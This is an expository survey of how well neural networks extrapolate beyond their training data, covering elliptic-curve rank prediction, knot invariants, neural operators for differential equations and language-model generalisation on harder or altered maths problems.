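The equation y² = x³ + 37 defines an elliptic curve. Two of its rational solutions (solutions in whole numbers or fractions) are (−1, 6) and (3, 8). The straight line through these points meets the curve again at (−7/4, 45/8), which is another rational solution, and repeating such steps gives more. Mordell proved that finitely many starting solutions are always enough to produce all the others. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions that each lead to infinitely many new ones, so a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational solutions.

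This curve has rank 2, but y² = x³ + 38 has rank 1. Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, uses the pair to show that a tiny change in the equation can alter the rank, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph hardly ever alters what the picture shows. Programs that compute the rank can be very slow on some curves and may never finish on others. A team led by Yang-Hui He had limited success predicting ranks from the equation's coefficients, but got well over 90% right using a few hundred numbers based on counts of solutions.

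These counts come from solving the equation modulo a prime p. The number a_p is p minus the count. Modulo 7, y² = x³ + 37 has eight solutions, so a₇ = −1. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured, roughly, that curves of higher rank have more solutions modulo p on average, which makes their a_p more negative. A single prime is not enough to see this, because y² = x³ + 38 has a lower rank than y² = x³ + 37 but has 12 solutions modulo 7.

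The conductor, N, of an elliptic curve is a whole number whose prime factors are the primes modulo which the curve has a sharp point or crosses itself. Counting solutions modulo small primes is easy even when N is huge and the rank is unknown. A network that predicts rank from these counts could therefore help mathematicians searching for curves of very high rank choose which ones to test with a slow calculation of the rank.

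### Training on smaller conductors

Kazalicki and Vlah (2022), in *Ranks of elliptic curves and deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights along a list. The inputs were each curve's conductor and its values of a_p for all primes p below 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The first of two collections of curves came from the LMFDB, a public database, and had conductors up to 3 × 10⁸ and ranks from 0 to 4. The second, which Kazalicki and Vlah built themselves, had about two million curves, with conductors up to 10³⁰ and ranks from 0 to 10.

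In the uniform-range test, the network trained on a random 80% of the curves below a cutoff and classified the other 20%, so this test was in-distribution. In the top-range test, it trained on all the curves below the cutoff and classified those above it. The cutoff was 10⁸ for the LMFDB and 10²⁹ for the custom collection. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. A network can't raise this score by always giving the most common rank.

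| Curves | Primes below | Uniform range | Top range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMFDB | 1,000 | 0.951 | 0.563 |
| LMFDB | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.929 |
| LMFDB | 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Custom | 1,000 | 0.613 | 0.215 |
| Custom | 10,000 | 0.722 | 0.302 |
| Custom | 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.366 |

The gap nearly closed on the LMFDB curves when the networks had enough primes, but it stayed wide on the custom curves, even though the test conductors were at most ten times larger than the largest in training. All these scores are probably a little high because Kazalicki and Vlah picked the best of ten networks for each test.

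The networks were better at recognising curves of high rank than at finding a curve's exact rank. When they only had to separate ranks 8, 9 and 10 from the rest of the custom collection, using primes below 100,000, they scored 0.943 in the uniform range and 0.808 in the top range. These scores are more relevant than the exact-rank scores for anyone using a network to screen candidates.

### Unfamiliar curves or harder ones?

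A lower score above the cutoff could mean the network learned something that only works for smaller conductors. It could also mean curves with large conductors are harder to classify, even for a network trained on similar ones.

There is clear evidence that they are harder. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri and colleagues took curves from four intervals of conductors, with between about 36,700 and 39,700 curves in each. They trained a separate network on each interval and tested it on new curves from the same interval:

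| Conductors | Accuracy with primes up to 10,000 | Accuracy with primes up to the largest conductor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 99.81% | 99.81% |
| 100,000 to 110,000 | 99.27% | 98.54% |
| 200,000 to 210,000 | 98.74% | 97.53% |
| 300,000 to 310,000 | 98.34% | 96.63% |

Each network was tested only on curves from its own interval, so the fall in accuracy from 99.81% to 98.34% occurred in distribution. The error rate rose almost ninefold while the number of training curves stayed about the same. Adding primes made the results worse, perhaps because the last network then had 26,800 inputs for each curve and only about 29,000 curves to learn from.

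A larger study makes it possible to estimate how much of a drop comes from unfamiliarity. In *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums*, Bujanović, Kazalicki and Vlah (2025) used 17.4 million curves with conductors up to 10⁹. They trained one network on the 4.9 million curves with conductors up to 10⁸ and tested it on the 12.5 million with larger conductors. They trained another on a random 60% of all the curves and tested it on a random 20%. The first network had a Matthews score of 0.795 (86.7% accuracy), and the second had a score of 0.856 (90.7% accuracy).

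About 72% of the curves in the uniform-range test have conductors above 10⁸. The second network was wrong on 9.3% of its test curves, so even if all its mistakes were on large conductors, it was wrong on at most 13.0% of those. The network trained without large conductors was wrong on 13.3% of them. If large conductors are at least as hard as average, the second network was also wrong on at least 9.3% of them. Leaving large conductors out of training therefore raised the error rate on them by between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points, though some of that increase may be because the second network trained on about twice as many curves.

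Most mistakes were confusions between ranks 0 and 1. In the top range, the first network predicted rank 1 for 21% of rank 0 curves, compared with 13% for the second network in the uniform range. But the first network was right on 99.8% of rank 3 curves and nearly all rank 4 curves.

### Mestre–Nagao sums

The networks seem to use two different signals in the values of a_p. Number theorists already knew the first, which is the Mestre–Nagao sum. One version adds up a_p over the primes up to some bound B that don't divide the conductor:

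S₀(B) = (1/log B) · Σ a_p · (log p)/p

If the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture holds, this should approach ½ − r for a curve of rank r as B grows, which is 0.5 for rank 0, −0.5 for rank 1 and −1.5 for rank 2. Each prime has weight (log p)/p regardless of the conductor.

The sum converges slowly, and a network can use it better if it is given the sum's value at several bounds. With only S₀(100,000) and the conductor as inputs, the networks of Bujanović and colleagues scored 0.686 in the top range and 0.712 in the uniform range. The scores of 0.795 and 0.856 came from networks that received two kinds of sum, each at eight bounds from 1,000 to 100,000.

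Bujanović and colleagues also let networks learn the weights for the primes. A network whose weights could vary with the conductor scored 0.732, slightly above the 0.712 for S₀(100,000). They tested these networks only in the uniform range, so it isn't known whether the learned weights would work for larger conductors.

### Murmurations

The second signal is a pattern called murmurations, which He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov reported in 2022. If one averages a_p over many curves with similar conductor N, the average rises and falls in a wave as p increases. The waves for rank 0 and rank 1 go in opposite directions. A prime's place in the wave depends on p/N, not on p alone.

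Bieri and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each a_p affected a network's score for each rank. Early in training, the pattern for rank 1 followed the murmuration wave. One would expect this from gradient descent, because its first steps shift the weights towards the difference between the average inputs for each rank. For ranks 0 and 1, that difference is the wave. For conductors up to 10,000, the network later gave more weight to small primes, as the Mestre–Nagao sums do. For conductors from 300,000 to 310,000, with primes up to 310,000, the wave remained visible throughout training.

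### Which signal should carry over?

If a network receives each a_p separately, the Mestre–Nagao signal should carry over to larger conductors better than murmurations, whose wave depends on p/N. For the prime 5,003, p/N is about 0.5 at a conductor of 10,000 but about 0.05 at 100,000, which is a different part of the wave. A network that had learned a fixed weight for each prime would apply the wrong part of the wave at the larger conductor, but its Mestre–Nagao weight for 5,003 would still be right. None of these studies tests this argument directly.

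In *Predicting root numbers with neural networks*, Pozdnyakov (2024) divided the primes up to N into 64 equal ranges and gave small networks the average a_p in each, which keeps the murmuration wave in the same place for every conductor. The networks trained on curves with conductors up to 16,384, then classified curves with conductors from 16,384 to 32,768 and from 32,768 to 65,536. Some networks predicted the rank, and others predicted the root number, which is 1 or −1 and should show whether the rank is even or odd. Pozdnyakov also trained networks without the primes up to N/16, where the Mestre–Nagao weights are largest.

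He repeated the experiment on related objects called degree-3 L-functions. Each combines an elliptic curve with a repeating pattern of 1, −1 and 0, which is added to the values of a_p/√p. For these, training went up to a conductor of 32,768. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the largest networks, which had three filters, or sets of learned weights:

| Prediction | Primes | Trained range | First doubling | Second doubling |
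|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | All | 99.0 | 97.3 | 94.9 |
| Rank | Without the smallest | 85.4 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Root number | All | 99.1 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Root number | Without the smallest | 88.6 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Root number, degree 3 | All | 98.3 | 94.2 | 69.7 |
| Root number, degree 3 | Without the smallest | 91.8 | 90.3 | 88.6 |

Without the smallest primes, most of the learned weights followed the murmuration wave, and accuracy on root numbers fell by only about two points over the two doublings. So murmurations can carry over to larger cases when the inputs are arranged by p/N. Accuracy on ranks fell much further. Murmurations separate rank 1 from rank 0, but telling rank 2 from rank 0 depends mainly on small primes. Curves of rank 2 also become more common as the conductor grows, which probably explains part of the fall.

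The most surprising results were in degree 3, where including the smallest primes raised accuracy from 91.8% to 98.3% in the trained range of conductors but lowered it from 88.6% to 69.7% in the second doubling above that range. A simpler network with one filter used all the primes and scored 95.4% in the trained range and 90.0% in the second doubling. The network with the best in-distribution score therefore did worst on larger conductors.

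The experiment doesn't fully separate the two signals, because the larger primes also contribute to Mestre–Nagao sums. It also can't show what happens to murmurations in networks that receive each a_p separately, like those of Kazalicki and Vlah.

### How many primes does a network need?

A signal that carries over to larger cases may still become too weak to use. Pozdnyakov argues that the largest prime a network needs to predict root numbers grows as some power of the conductor N. He trained separate networks on conductors from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵, using primes up to about (log N)³, and concluded that so few primes don't seem to be enough as N grows. For conductors near 10¹⁰, he also tried a set of primes near N/25, where the murmuration wave has its first peak. Accuracy with these primes was 52.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

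This suggests why the custom curves were so hard. Primes below 100,000 are a very small sample for a conductor near 10³⁰, and the scores were still rising when Kazalicki and Vlah added more primes. Under a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, about (log N)² primes are enough in principle to identify a curve of conductor N up to a relation that preserves its rank. But Pozdnyakov knew of no method that gets the root number from fewer than about √N primes, or 10¹⁵ when N is 10³⁰. A network may therefore score low in the top range because its inputs are inadequate, not because it learned the wrong rule.

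### Cases that nobody has worked out

These scores cover only curves whose rank was already known. To label their custom collection, Kazalicki and Vlah ran a program that computes ranks and discarded every curve on which it failed. The program can't determine the rank of curves with a certain algebraic obstruction, so those curves are missing from both the training data and the tests. They also aimed for high ranks by building curves through up to eight randomly chosen rational points, and 26% of the collection has rank 4, compared with 0.05% of the LMFDB.

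A knot is a closed loop in space, and its invariants are quantities that stay the same when one deforms the loop without cutting it. Networks train on knots whose invariants are known, but researchers want predictions for knots whose invariants are unknown. In *A neural network approach to predicting and computing knot invariants*, Hughes (2016) warned that the two groups may differ fundamentally, and that these differences may be why the unknown invariants are hard to compute.

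Hughes trained neural networks to predict a knot's slice genus, which is the smallest number of handles on a surface in four-dimensional space that has the knot as its edge. The data came from the 2,977 knots that can be drawn with at most 12 crossings. On knots held out of training, the networks were right 93.70% of the time, compared with 71.69% for a baseline that combined known bounds. While Hughes was preparing the paper, McCoy worked out the slice genus of 615 more knots with 11 or 12 crossings. Hughes's network had predicted 596 of them (96.91%) correctly.

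Knots that had been too hard for earlier methods were no harder for the network. This is encouraging, but the 615 knots were no larger than those in training, and they were the ones that McCoy's method could solve, so the network remained untested on knots that were still unsolved.

### A conjecture that fitted millions of knots

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used a network to look for a new theorem. They trained it to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that mathematicians compute algebraically, from geometric measurements of the space around the knot. It was right on 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for the baseline. Three of the measurements accounted for nearly all of its success.

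The mathematicians on the team combined these three into a single quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far a parallelogram associated with the knot leans away from a rectangle. A straight-line formula using only the slope also reached 78%. The slope is usually close to twice the signature. For the knot 12a52, for example, twice the signature is −16 and the slope is −18.6. The team conjectured that the difference could never be greater than a fixed multiple of the volume of the space around the knot, plus a constant:

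|2 · signature − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂

The conjecture agreed with several large data sets, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random drawings with 80 crossings. But the team found counterexamples by building knots from braids in which the same strands twist round each other several times and the whole pattern repeats. Drawings of these knots had between 10 and 60 crossings, so testing only on larger random knots might never have shown that the conjecture was false.

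Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain why the bound fails in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. Adding q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by −9q and twice the signature by −8q, apart from a bounded error. After 100 twists, the two quantities have moved about 100 apart, but the volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ makes the bound hold for all these knots.

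The missing quantity was the injectivity radius, which is roughly half the length of the shortest closed loop in the space around the knot, leaving out the region next to the knot itself. Heavy twisting creates very short loops. In most knots the radius isn't particularly small, even when the volume is large, so random samples gave little sign that it mattered. With this quantity included, the team proved that

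|2 · signature − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

for every hyperbolic knot, the type to which the geometry applies and to which most knots belong. They also proved a version that uses only the volume, after correcting the slope for short loops that link with the knot an odd number of times.

The theorem doesn't give the value of c. The computed examples show that c must be at least 0.234, and Davies and colleagues suggest that 0.3 may be enough. Like the first conjecture, that estimate is based on the knots they sampled, and a more unusual family of knots could still require a larger c.

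## Do networks that solve differential equations work at unseen parameter values?

A differential equation relates a quantity to its rates of change. The heat equation, for example, relates how fast the temperature changes at each point of a metal rod to the temperatures nearby. Solving it means finding the later temperatures from the starting ones. Standard programs do this in many small steps of space and time, and have to start again for each new problem. A neural operator is a network that learns the mapping from an equation's starting state or coefficients to its solution, so one trained network can quickly solve many related problems.

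The coefficients are the equation's parameters. Viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists flowing. The Reynolds number is the flow's speed times its size, divided by the viscosity, so thinner fluids have higher Reynolds numbers. The advection speed is how fast a current carries a substance along, and the diffusion coefficient is how fast the substance spreads out. Trying every combination of ten values for each of three parameters takes 1,000 simulations, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs*, a survey written largely by an AI model. Engineers would therefore like to simulate a few combinations and have a network predict the rest.

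### Errors of degree

A temperature that is off by 1% may be good enough, so researchers usually report relative error, the size of the difference between prediction and solution divided by the size of the solution. A network that predicts zero everywhere has an error of 100%, and one that predicts a wave upside down has an error of 200%. A common baseline is persistence, which predicts that the last observed state never changes.

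An average error can hide large differences within the training range. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, trained and tested several networks on flows with Reynolds numbers from 500 to 1,000. They divided the squared error by the variance of the solution, so a network that always predicted the average would score about 1. One network scored roughly 0.4 at the low end of the range and almost zero at the high end.

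### Smooth shifts and changes of regime

A differential equation, like addition, keeps the same rule in every regime, but its solutions can behave differently when a parameter changes. For example, raising the Reynolds number can make a smooth flow turbulent. Zhang and colleagues note that solutions can also split into several branches or form shocks at critical parameter values, where smooth interpolation is impossible.

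Such a change can happen within a tiny interval. A frictionless swing with natural frequency 2, pushed at frequency k, has a response proportional to 1/(4 − k²). This expression equals 0.57 at k = 1.5, 2.56 at k = 1.9 and −2.44 at k = 2.1. A network trained on frequencies up to 1.9 would probably predict a large positive response at 2.1, which has the wrong sign.

Mou and colleagues trained a network on flows with viscosities from 0.005 to 0.01 and tested it at 0.004. The network learns modes, which are basic shapes that combine to reproduce a flow, and its modes at 0.004 remained consistent with those computed from a simulation. This is a smooth shift, since the fluid is only slightly thinner than those in training and its flow should look much the same.

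The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues trained networks on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen unless viscosity smooths them. Training viscosities ran from 0.0005 to 0.05, and the 1,001 test values were evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1. About 96% of the test values were above the training range, up to 20 times its upper limit. Yet the squared error was only 0.003 of the variance, and the error of a simpler network was 0.008 on the same measure. Raising the viscosity removes fine detail from the flow and lowering it adds detail, so most of these tests were probably easier than the training problems.

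### Tests at ten and a hundred times the Reynolds number

Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, trained networks on two-dimensional flows at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at about 10,000 and 100,000. Each flow was represented as a series of 64×64 frames of the fluid's rate of spin. The networks received ten frames and predicted the next ten one at a time, using their own predictions as input for later ones.

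Shi compared several ways of representing the flow. A Fourier neural operator, or FNO, breaks each picture into waves that span the whole grid. A U-Net processes small patches at several scales and has direct links that carry fine detail to its output. Shi also tried a lookup method that learns no dynamics. It finds the most similar state among 156,000 training examples and applies the change that followed it. One version compared the raw pictures, another described each picture by 36 patterns that cover the whole grid, and a third compressed it to 64 numbers with a trained network. These are the relative errors in per cent:

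| Method | Reynolds number 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | – | 61.1 | 64.9 |
| Patch-based network without direct links | 1.3 | 48.8 | – |
| FNO | 1.1 | 46.7 | 63.1 |
| Lookup, 36 patterns | – | 41.8 | – |
| Lookup, raw pictures | – | 41.0 | – |
| Lookup, compressed pictures | – | 38.3 | 65.7 |
| U-Net | 3.0 | 34.7 | 58.9 |

All the methods beat persistence (predicting no change) at 10,000, but none was accurate. At 100,000, the best was only six points better than persistence. In-distribution scores were a poor guide to performance at unseen values, because the FNO did better than the U-Net at 1,000 but much worse at 10,000. Training one U-Net for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 cut its error at 1,000 from 3.3% to 1.5%, but left its error at 10,000 at 33.9%.

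Much of the lookup method's error came from drift, in which each mistake made the next state less realistic and so harder to match with a training example. When Shi matched the true state at every step, the error at 10,000 fell from 38.3% to 26.5%. The changes borrowed from the thicker fluid then pointed in roughly the right direction but averaged only 41% of the correct size. Doubling them reduced the error to 24.3%.

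Shi concludes that the representation of the flow largely determines how well a method transfers. The results for the three lookup methods support this fairly well. The comparison between the U-Net and the FNO is weaker evidence, because the U-Net had about 17 times as many weights and different training settings. Every network trained only at 1,000, so the study can't show how much of the error would remain if a network were trained at 10,000. The same problem arose with elliptic curves of large conductor.

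### Building an unseen equation from learned parts

The advection–diffusion equation describes a substance that a current carries along while it spreads out:

∂u/∂t = D · ∂²u/∂x² − c · ∂u/∂x

Here u is the concentration, c is the advection speed and D is the diffusion coefficient. In *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DISCO on advection alone, with speeds from 0.01 to 1, and on diffusion alone, with coefficients from 0.001 to 1.

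DISCO reads 16 snapshots of a process and produces the weights of a small network, or operator, that moves the state forward in time. Serrano and colleagues collected 256 of these operators from the training data. For a new process, their method works as follows:

1. It tests every operator on the 16 snapshots observed so far and keeps the best four.
2. It tries adding each other operator to those four and keeps the best four combinations. It repeats this until the improvement is below 5% or a combination has five operators.
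3. To predict later states, it applies the chosen operators one after another within each time step.

A process with c = 0.5 and D = 0.3 can thus be split into a shift followed by a blur. An advection speed of 2.5 can be split into two shifts at speed 1 and one at speed 0.5, so the method reaches a speed outside the range by adding speeds inside it. With five operators it could reach a speed of at most 5, and the tests went up to 3.

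For each problem, the table gives the relative error over 34 predicted steps and the search time on one A100 graphics processor. The third column shows the best of four rival methods.

| Test | DISCO alone | Best rival | With search | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects, c and D from 0 to 1 | 17.0% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 21 s |
| Advection speed from 1 to 3 | 76.8% | 49.2% | 5.2% | 26 s |
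| Diffusion coefficient from 1 to 3 | 15.9% | 16.6% | 0.2% | 26 s |

The gains are large, but the search takes a lot of computation. Each round applies an operator about 16,000 times (4 × 256 × 16), and Serrano and colleagues warn that this could become a bottleneck in three dimensions. The main alternative is to adjust the network's weights to fit the 16 snapshots. That took 57 seconds to reach 3.4% on the combined problem, and the same number of adjustment steps made the predictions blow up on both beyond-range tests.

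The method also predicted viscous fluid flow after training on frictionless flow and on pure diffusion. Its error was 6.6%, compared with 57.2% for DISCO alone and 19.8% for the best competing method. The viscosities matched those in training, so only the combination of flow and diffusion was new.

The search becomes less accurate when the equation contains a term that no operator in the collection can represent. Serrano and colleagues added a nonlinear term of this kind in a test with c = 0.5 and D = 0.3. The error rose from 5.5% without the term to 18.4% at a strength of 0.25 and 79.7% at a strength of 1, where DISCO alone had an error of 81.7%. At a strength of 1, the chosen operators implied a diffusion coefficient of 0.048 instead of 0.3, although they still gave almost the right advection speed.

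### Values outside the interval and equations outside the set

Li and colleagues also tested their network outside its training range, on advection in two dimensions. The fixed values at the edges of the region, or the flows across those edges, lay between −10 and 10 in training, and between 10 and 15 or between −15 and −10 in the test. The overall strength of the current was also outside its training range. The network receives the parameters as inputs and uses them to choose between several sets of weights. Its squared error was 0.083 of the variance, compared with 0.080 on the ordinary test. The best competing method had an error of 0.278.

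The network was almost as accurate outside the training range as inside it, but it wasn't very accurate in either. A squared error of 0.08 means a typical error of about 28% of the solution's standard deviation. The shift was also gentle, and nothing comparable to turbulence appears at the new values. Advection is linear, so multiplying all the starting and boundary values by 1.5 multiplies the solution by 1.5. A current twice as strong carries the substance along the same path in half the time.

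An in-context operator network uses several solved examples of an equation to solve another case of it. A new equation is a harder test for such a network than new parameter values. Mahowald (2026), in *Generalization Limits of In-Context Operator Networks for Higher-Order Partial Differential Equations*, trained one on 19 types of problem. Its errors were about ten times larger on types outside the training set. Extra examples generally reduced the error on familiar types, but made almost no difference on the heat equation, which was not in training.

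Mahowald describes the heat predictions as directionally correct in five of six cases, though the network smoothed sharp changes too much and underestimated the peaks. Persistence, which predicts no change, might also have done well, because the test covered a time of 0.1 with diffusion coefficients of at most 0.01. On a rod of length 1 with its ends held at zero, the broadest temperature wave loses only about 1% of its height in that time.

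### Predicting the error from the input's frequencies

It would help to know in advance which inputs a network will get wrong. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, propose a way to do this for Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential that a set of charges produces. One can split the input into waves, each with a number λ that is larger for finer waves. The exact solution divides the strength f of each wave by λ. Dong and Cheng's model learns a single curve h(λ), which should equal 1/λ, and its error is

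error² = Σ λ · (1/λ − h(λ))² · f²

Each term combines the curve's error at one frequency with the input's energy at that frequency. The same model can therefore be accurate on an input made of broad waves but inaccurate on one made of fine waves.

Dong and Cheng trained the model on frequencies up to 12. When test inputs also contained frequencies up to 28, the error had a correlation of 0.94 with the energy at frequencies above 12, and 0.31 with a measure based only on the trained frequencies. In another test, every input stayed within the trained frequencies, but the energy shifted towards the low or the high end. Their main predictor had a correlation of 1.000 with the error in that test.

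That perfect score is unsurprising, because the predictor is the error formula itself. It takes an average of the curve's mistakes, weighted by the input's energy, and multiplies it by the size of the input. For inputs within the trained frequencies, this gives the exact error. Calculating the predictor also requires the true value 1/λ for every wave, and those values are enough to solve the equation without a network.

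The correlation of 0.94 is more useful, since measuring the energy above 12 requires only the input and the training limit. But Dong and Cheng tested only Poisson's equation, and they changed the input, not a parameter of the equation. In a turbulent flow, waves exchange energy, so a flow that starts with only broad waves soon develops fine ones, and the starting state alone would be a poor guide to the error.

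### Does built-in physics restore extrapolation?

Building the equation into a network might help it extrapolate, because the equation has the same form at every parameter value. Physics-informed neural networks are the best-known attempt. Their training penalises violations of the equation at sampled points, as well as any mismatch with data. Calculating the equation penalty doesn't require a known solution, so researchers can apply it at parameter values that nobody has simulated. But those values then become part of the training range, and nothing enforces the equation outside it.

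Li and colleagues compared their network with a physics-informed neural operator on problems with varying parameters and boundary conditions. On the heat equation, the physics-informed operator had a squared error of 2.98 times the variance, worse than always predicting the average, while their own network had 0.36. On advection, the errors were 0.353 for the physics-informed operator and 0.080 for their network. But the physics-informed operator didn't receive the parameters as inputs, so it had to give the same answer to problems that had the same starting state but different solutions. The results therefore show the effect of withholding the parameters more than a failure of physics-informed training.

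Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*. They calculated the viscous part of a fluid equation with a fixed formula and left only the remaining terms to the network. On new starting flows and new coefficients, this method's relative error was 11.6%, with a spread of 1.6 points between runs. A network of the same size that learned the whole rate of change had an error of 12.8%, with a spread of 0.8 points, so the benefit of the fixed formula is uncertain. A network that predicted the next state directly had an error of 48.2%, so learning a rate of change helped much more than supplying the viscous term. Even the best of the three methods had about four times its in-distribution error of 3.0%.

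Cheng, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2026), in *Equation Recast for Canonical Operator Learning Across Parametric PDEs*, instead use the equation during prediction. Their network learns to solve the equation at one reference value of the parameter. For any other value, they move the difference between the new equation and the reference equation to the side with the known input, and solve with the network. They then use the solution to update the difference, and repeat.

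In a one-number version, suppose the equation is p·u = S and the network can only divide by 4. For p = 5 and S = 10, the method repeatedly replaces u with (10 − u)/4. Starting from 0, this gives 2.5, 1.875, 2.03 and 1.99, which approaches the right answer of 2. For p = 9 and S = 18, it replaces u with (18 − 5u)/4, which gives 4.5, −1.1, 5.9 and −2.9, moving further from 2 each time. The method works only when p is less than 4 away from the reference value, which is also 4 here.

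Cheng and colleagues applied the method to flows with Reynolds numbers from 50 to 400, using a reference value of 250. The network doesn't have to learn how the solution depends on the Reynolds number, because the known equation supplies that. The method can still fail near a resonance like the one in the swing example, but the user can tell because the iteration slows down or diverges. The iteration can also converge to a wrong solution if the updated inputs differ from those in training and the network is inaccurate on them.

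## Do large language models handle larger numbers and harder versions than they were trained on?

Someone who trains a small transformer on ten-digit sums knows that eleven-digit sums are new to it. It is much harder to know what is new to a large language model, because its training text is vast and companies rarely publish it. That text may include a test problem and its answer, which researchers call contamination. Newer models may be more affected. On one public set of tax-law questions, *Reasoners or Translators* (2026) estimated contamination of about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for the older GPT-4.1.

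Researchers work around this in two ways. Some fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on problems from a range they choose, then test it outside that range. Others change the numbers in public problems so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

### Fine-tuning on a chosen range

Sun and colleagues built the OMEGA benchmark in June 2025 from 40 problem generators, each with adjustable complexity. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights, by reinforcement learning. In this method the model writes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each experiment used 1,000 training problems and tested one of three kinds of novelty:

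| What is new | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular dodecagon, which has 12 sides |
| Combination of skills | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
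| Strategy | Count the five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words one can form from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

The two polynomials factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. In the last row, going through the cases works for the training problem and gives 130 words. The test problem has many more cases when n is large, but a shortcut is to subtract the words that use a letter too often. Three letters can form 3ⁿ words of length n, and only three (all a's, all b's and all c's) use a letter too often, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

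Fine-tuning helped most with complexity. On logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, training on the two easiest levels added 61 percentage points at those levels and 53 at the next one. In geometry, it added 31 points at the trained levels but 8 at the next. The gain was smaller still for greatest common divisors, where complexity is measured by the size of the answer. Accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

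The model had more trouble combining skills. Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% to over 80%, but on problems that needed two separately trained skills, accuracy usually rose by six percentage points or less, and on the polynomial problem it did not rise at all. The largest gain on combined skills was 15 points, and most of it disappeared when Sun and colleagues trained the model on similar skills instead of the exact ones the test needed.

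The model almost never found a new strategy, and its accuracy on tests that required one was often 0%. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one test, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler cases. On matrix rank, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on new ones, because the model relied more on a method that didn't suit them.

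These experiments control only fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The model could already solve some of the problems before then, and nobody outside the company that made it knows which harder ones it had seen. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of the model specialised for mathematics, but both models were small, and fine-tuning on 1,000 problems is brief.

### Short chains of reasoning and long ones

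In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved conditions under which reinforcement learning on problems with few steps carries over to problems with many. In their task, the input lists the arrows of two separate chains of n points in any order, followed by a starting point. The network has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down other points before answering, but training rewards only the final answer.

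They first show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always solve this in one step. Their main theorem concerns a network that writes out its steps. Suppose a share c of the training problems start within s steps of the end, where s doesn't depend on the length of the chains. Then after a training time of order n²/(cε²), the network follows the arrow forwards at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, from any starting point. But if the distance from the start to the end is at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length in every training problem, the network barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

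This happens because the reward carries almost no information on long problems. Suppose an untrained network has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random point on either chain. If it starts two steps from the end and otherwise moves forwards, it reaches the end without a jump 81% of the time, so moving forwards is usually rewarded. From 50 steps away, it does so only 0.5% of the time. Its final answer is then right about half the time whatever it does on the other steps, so the reward barely favours moving forwards.

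The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer that already has a slight preference for moving forwards. The proof also requires a gap in the training data between the easy problems and the hard ones, though the experiments suggest that this isn't necessary in practice. A more important limit is that every input contains both complete chains, so a harder problem needs more steps but the input is no longer, whereas a longer sum involves both more steps and a longer input.

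Ran-Milo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables are defined by others. They tested it on problems of complexity 15, a measure of how much reasoning the answer takes:

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

One model scored almost 39 points higher after training on easier problems than after training on the test distribution. A second model, tested at complexity 20, scored 43.2% after training only at that level and 78.7% after training on levels 1 to 17. Variety alone doesn't explain the benefit, because easy problems still helped when the number of different levels was the same. Charton's networks had similarly improved on large numbers by training on more small ones.

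Training only on very easy problems failed too. The theorem doesn't predict this failure, since it allows every training problem to start near the end. So researchers still only partly understand which condition on the training data matters in practice.

### Changing the numbers in a familiar problem

The best-known set of altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. It turns 100 school word problems from the public GSM8K collection into templates and fills in new values. Ni (2026) reports in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that changing only the values could significantly lower the accuracy of the models of the time, and that adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by up to 65% in some of them.

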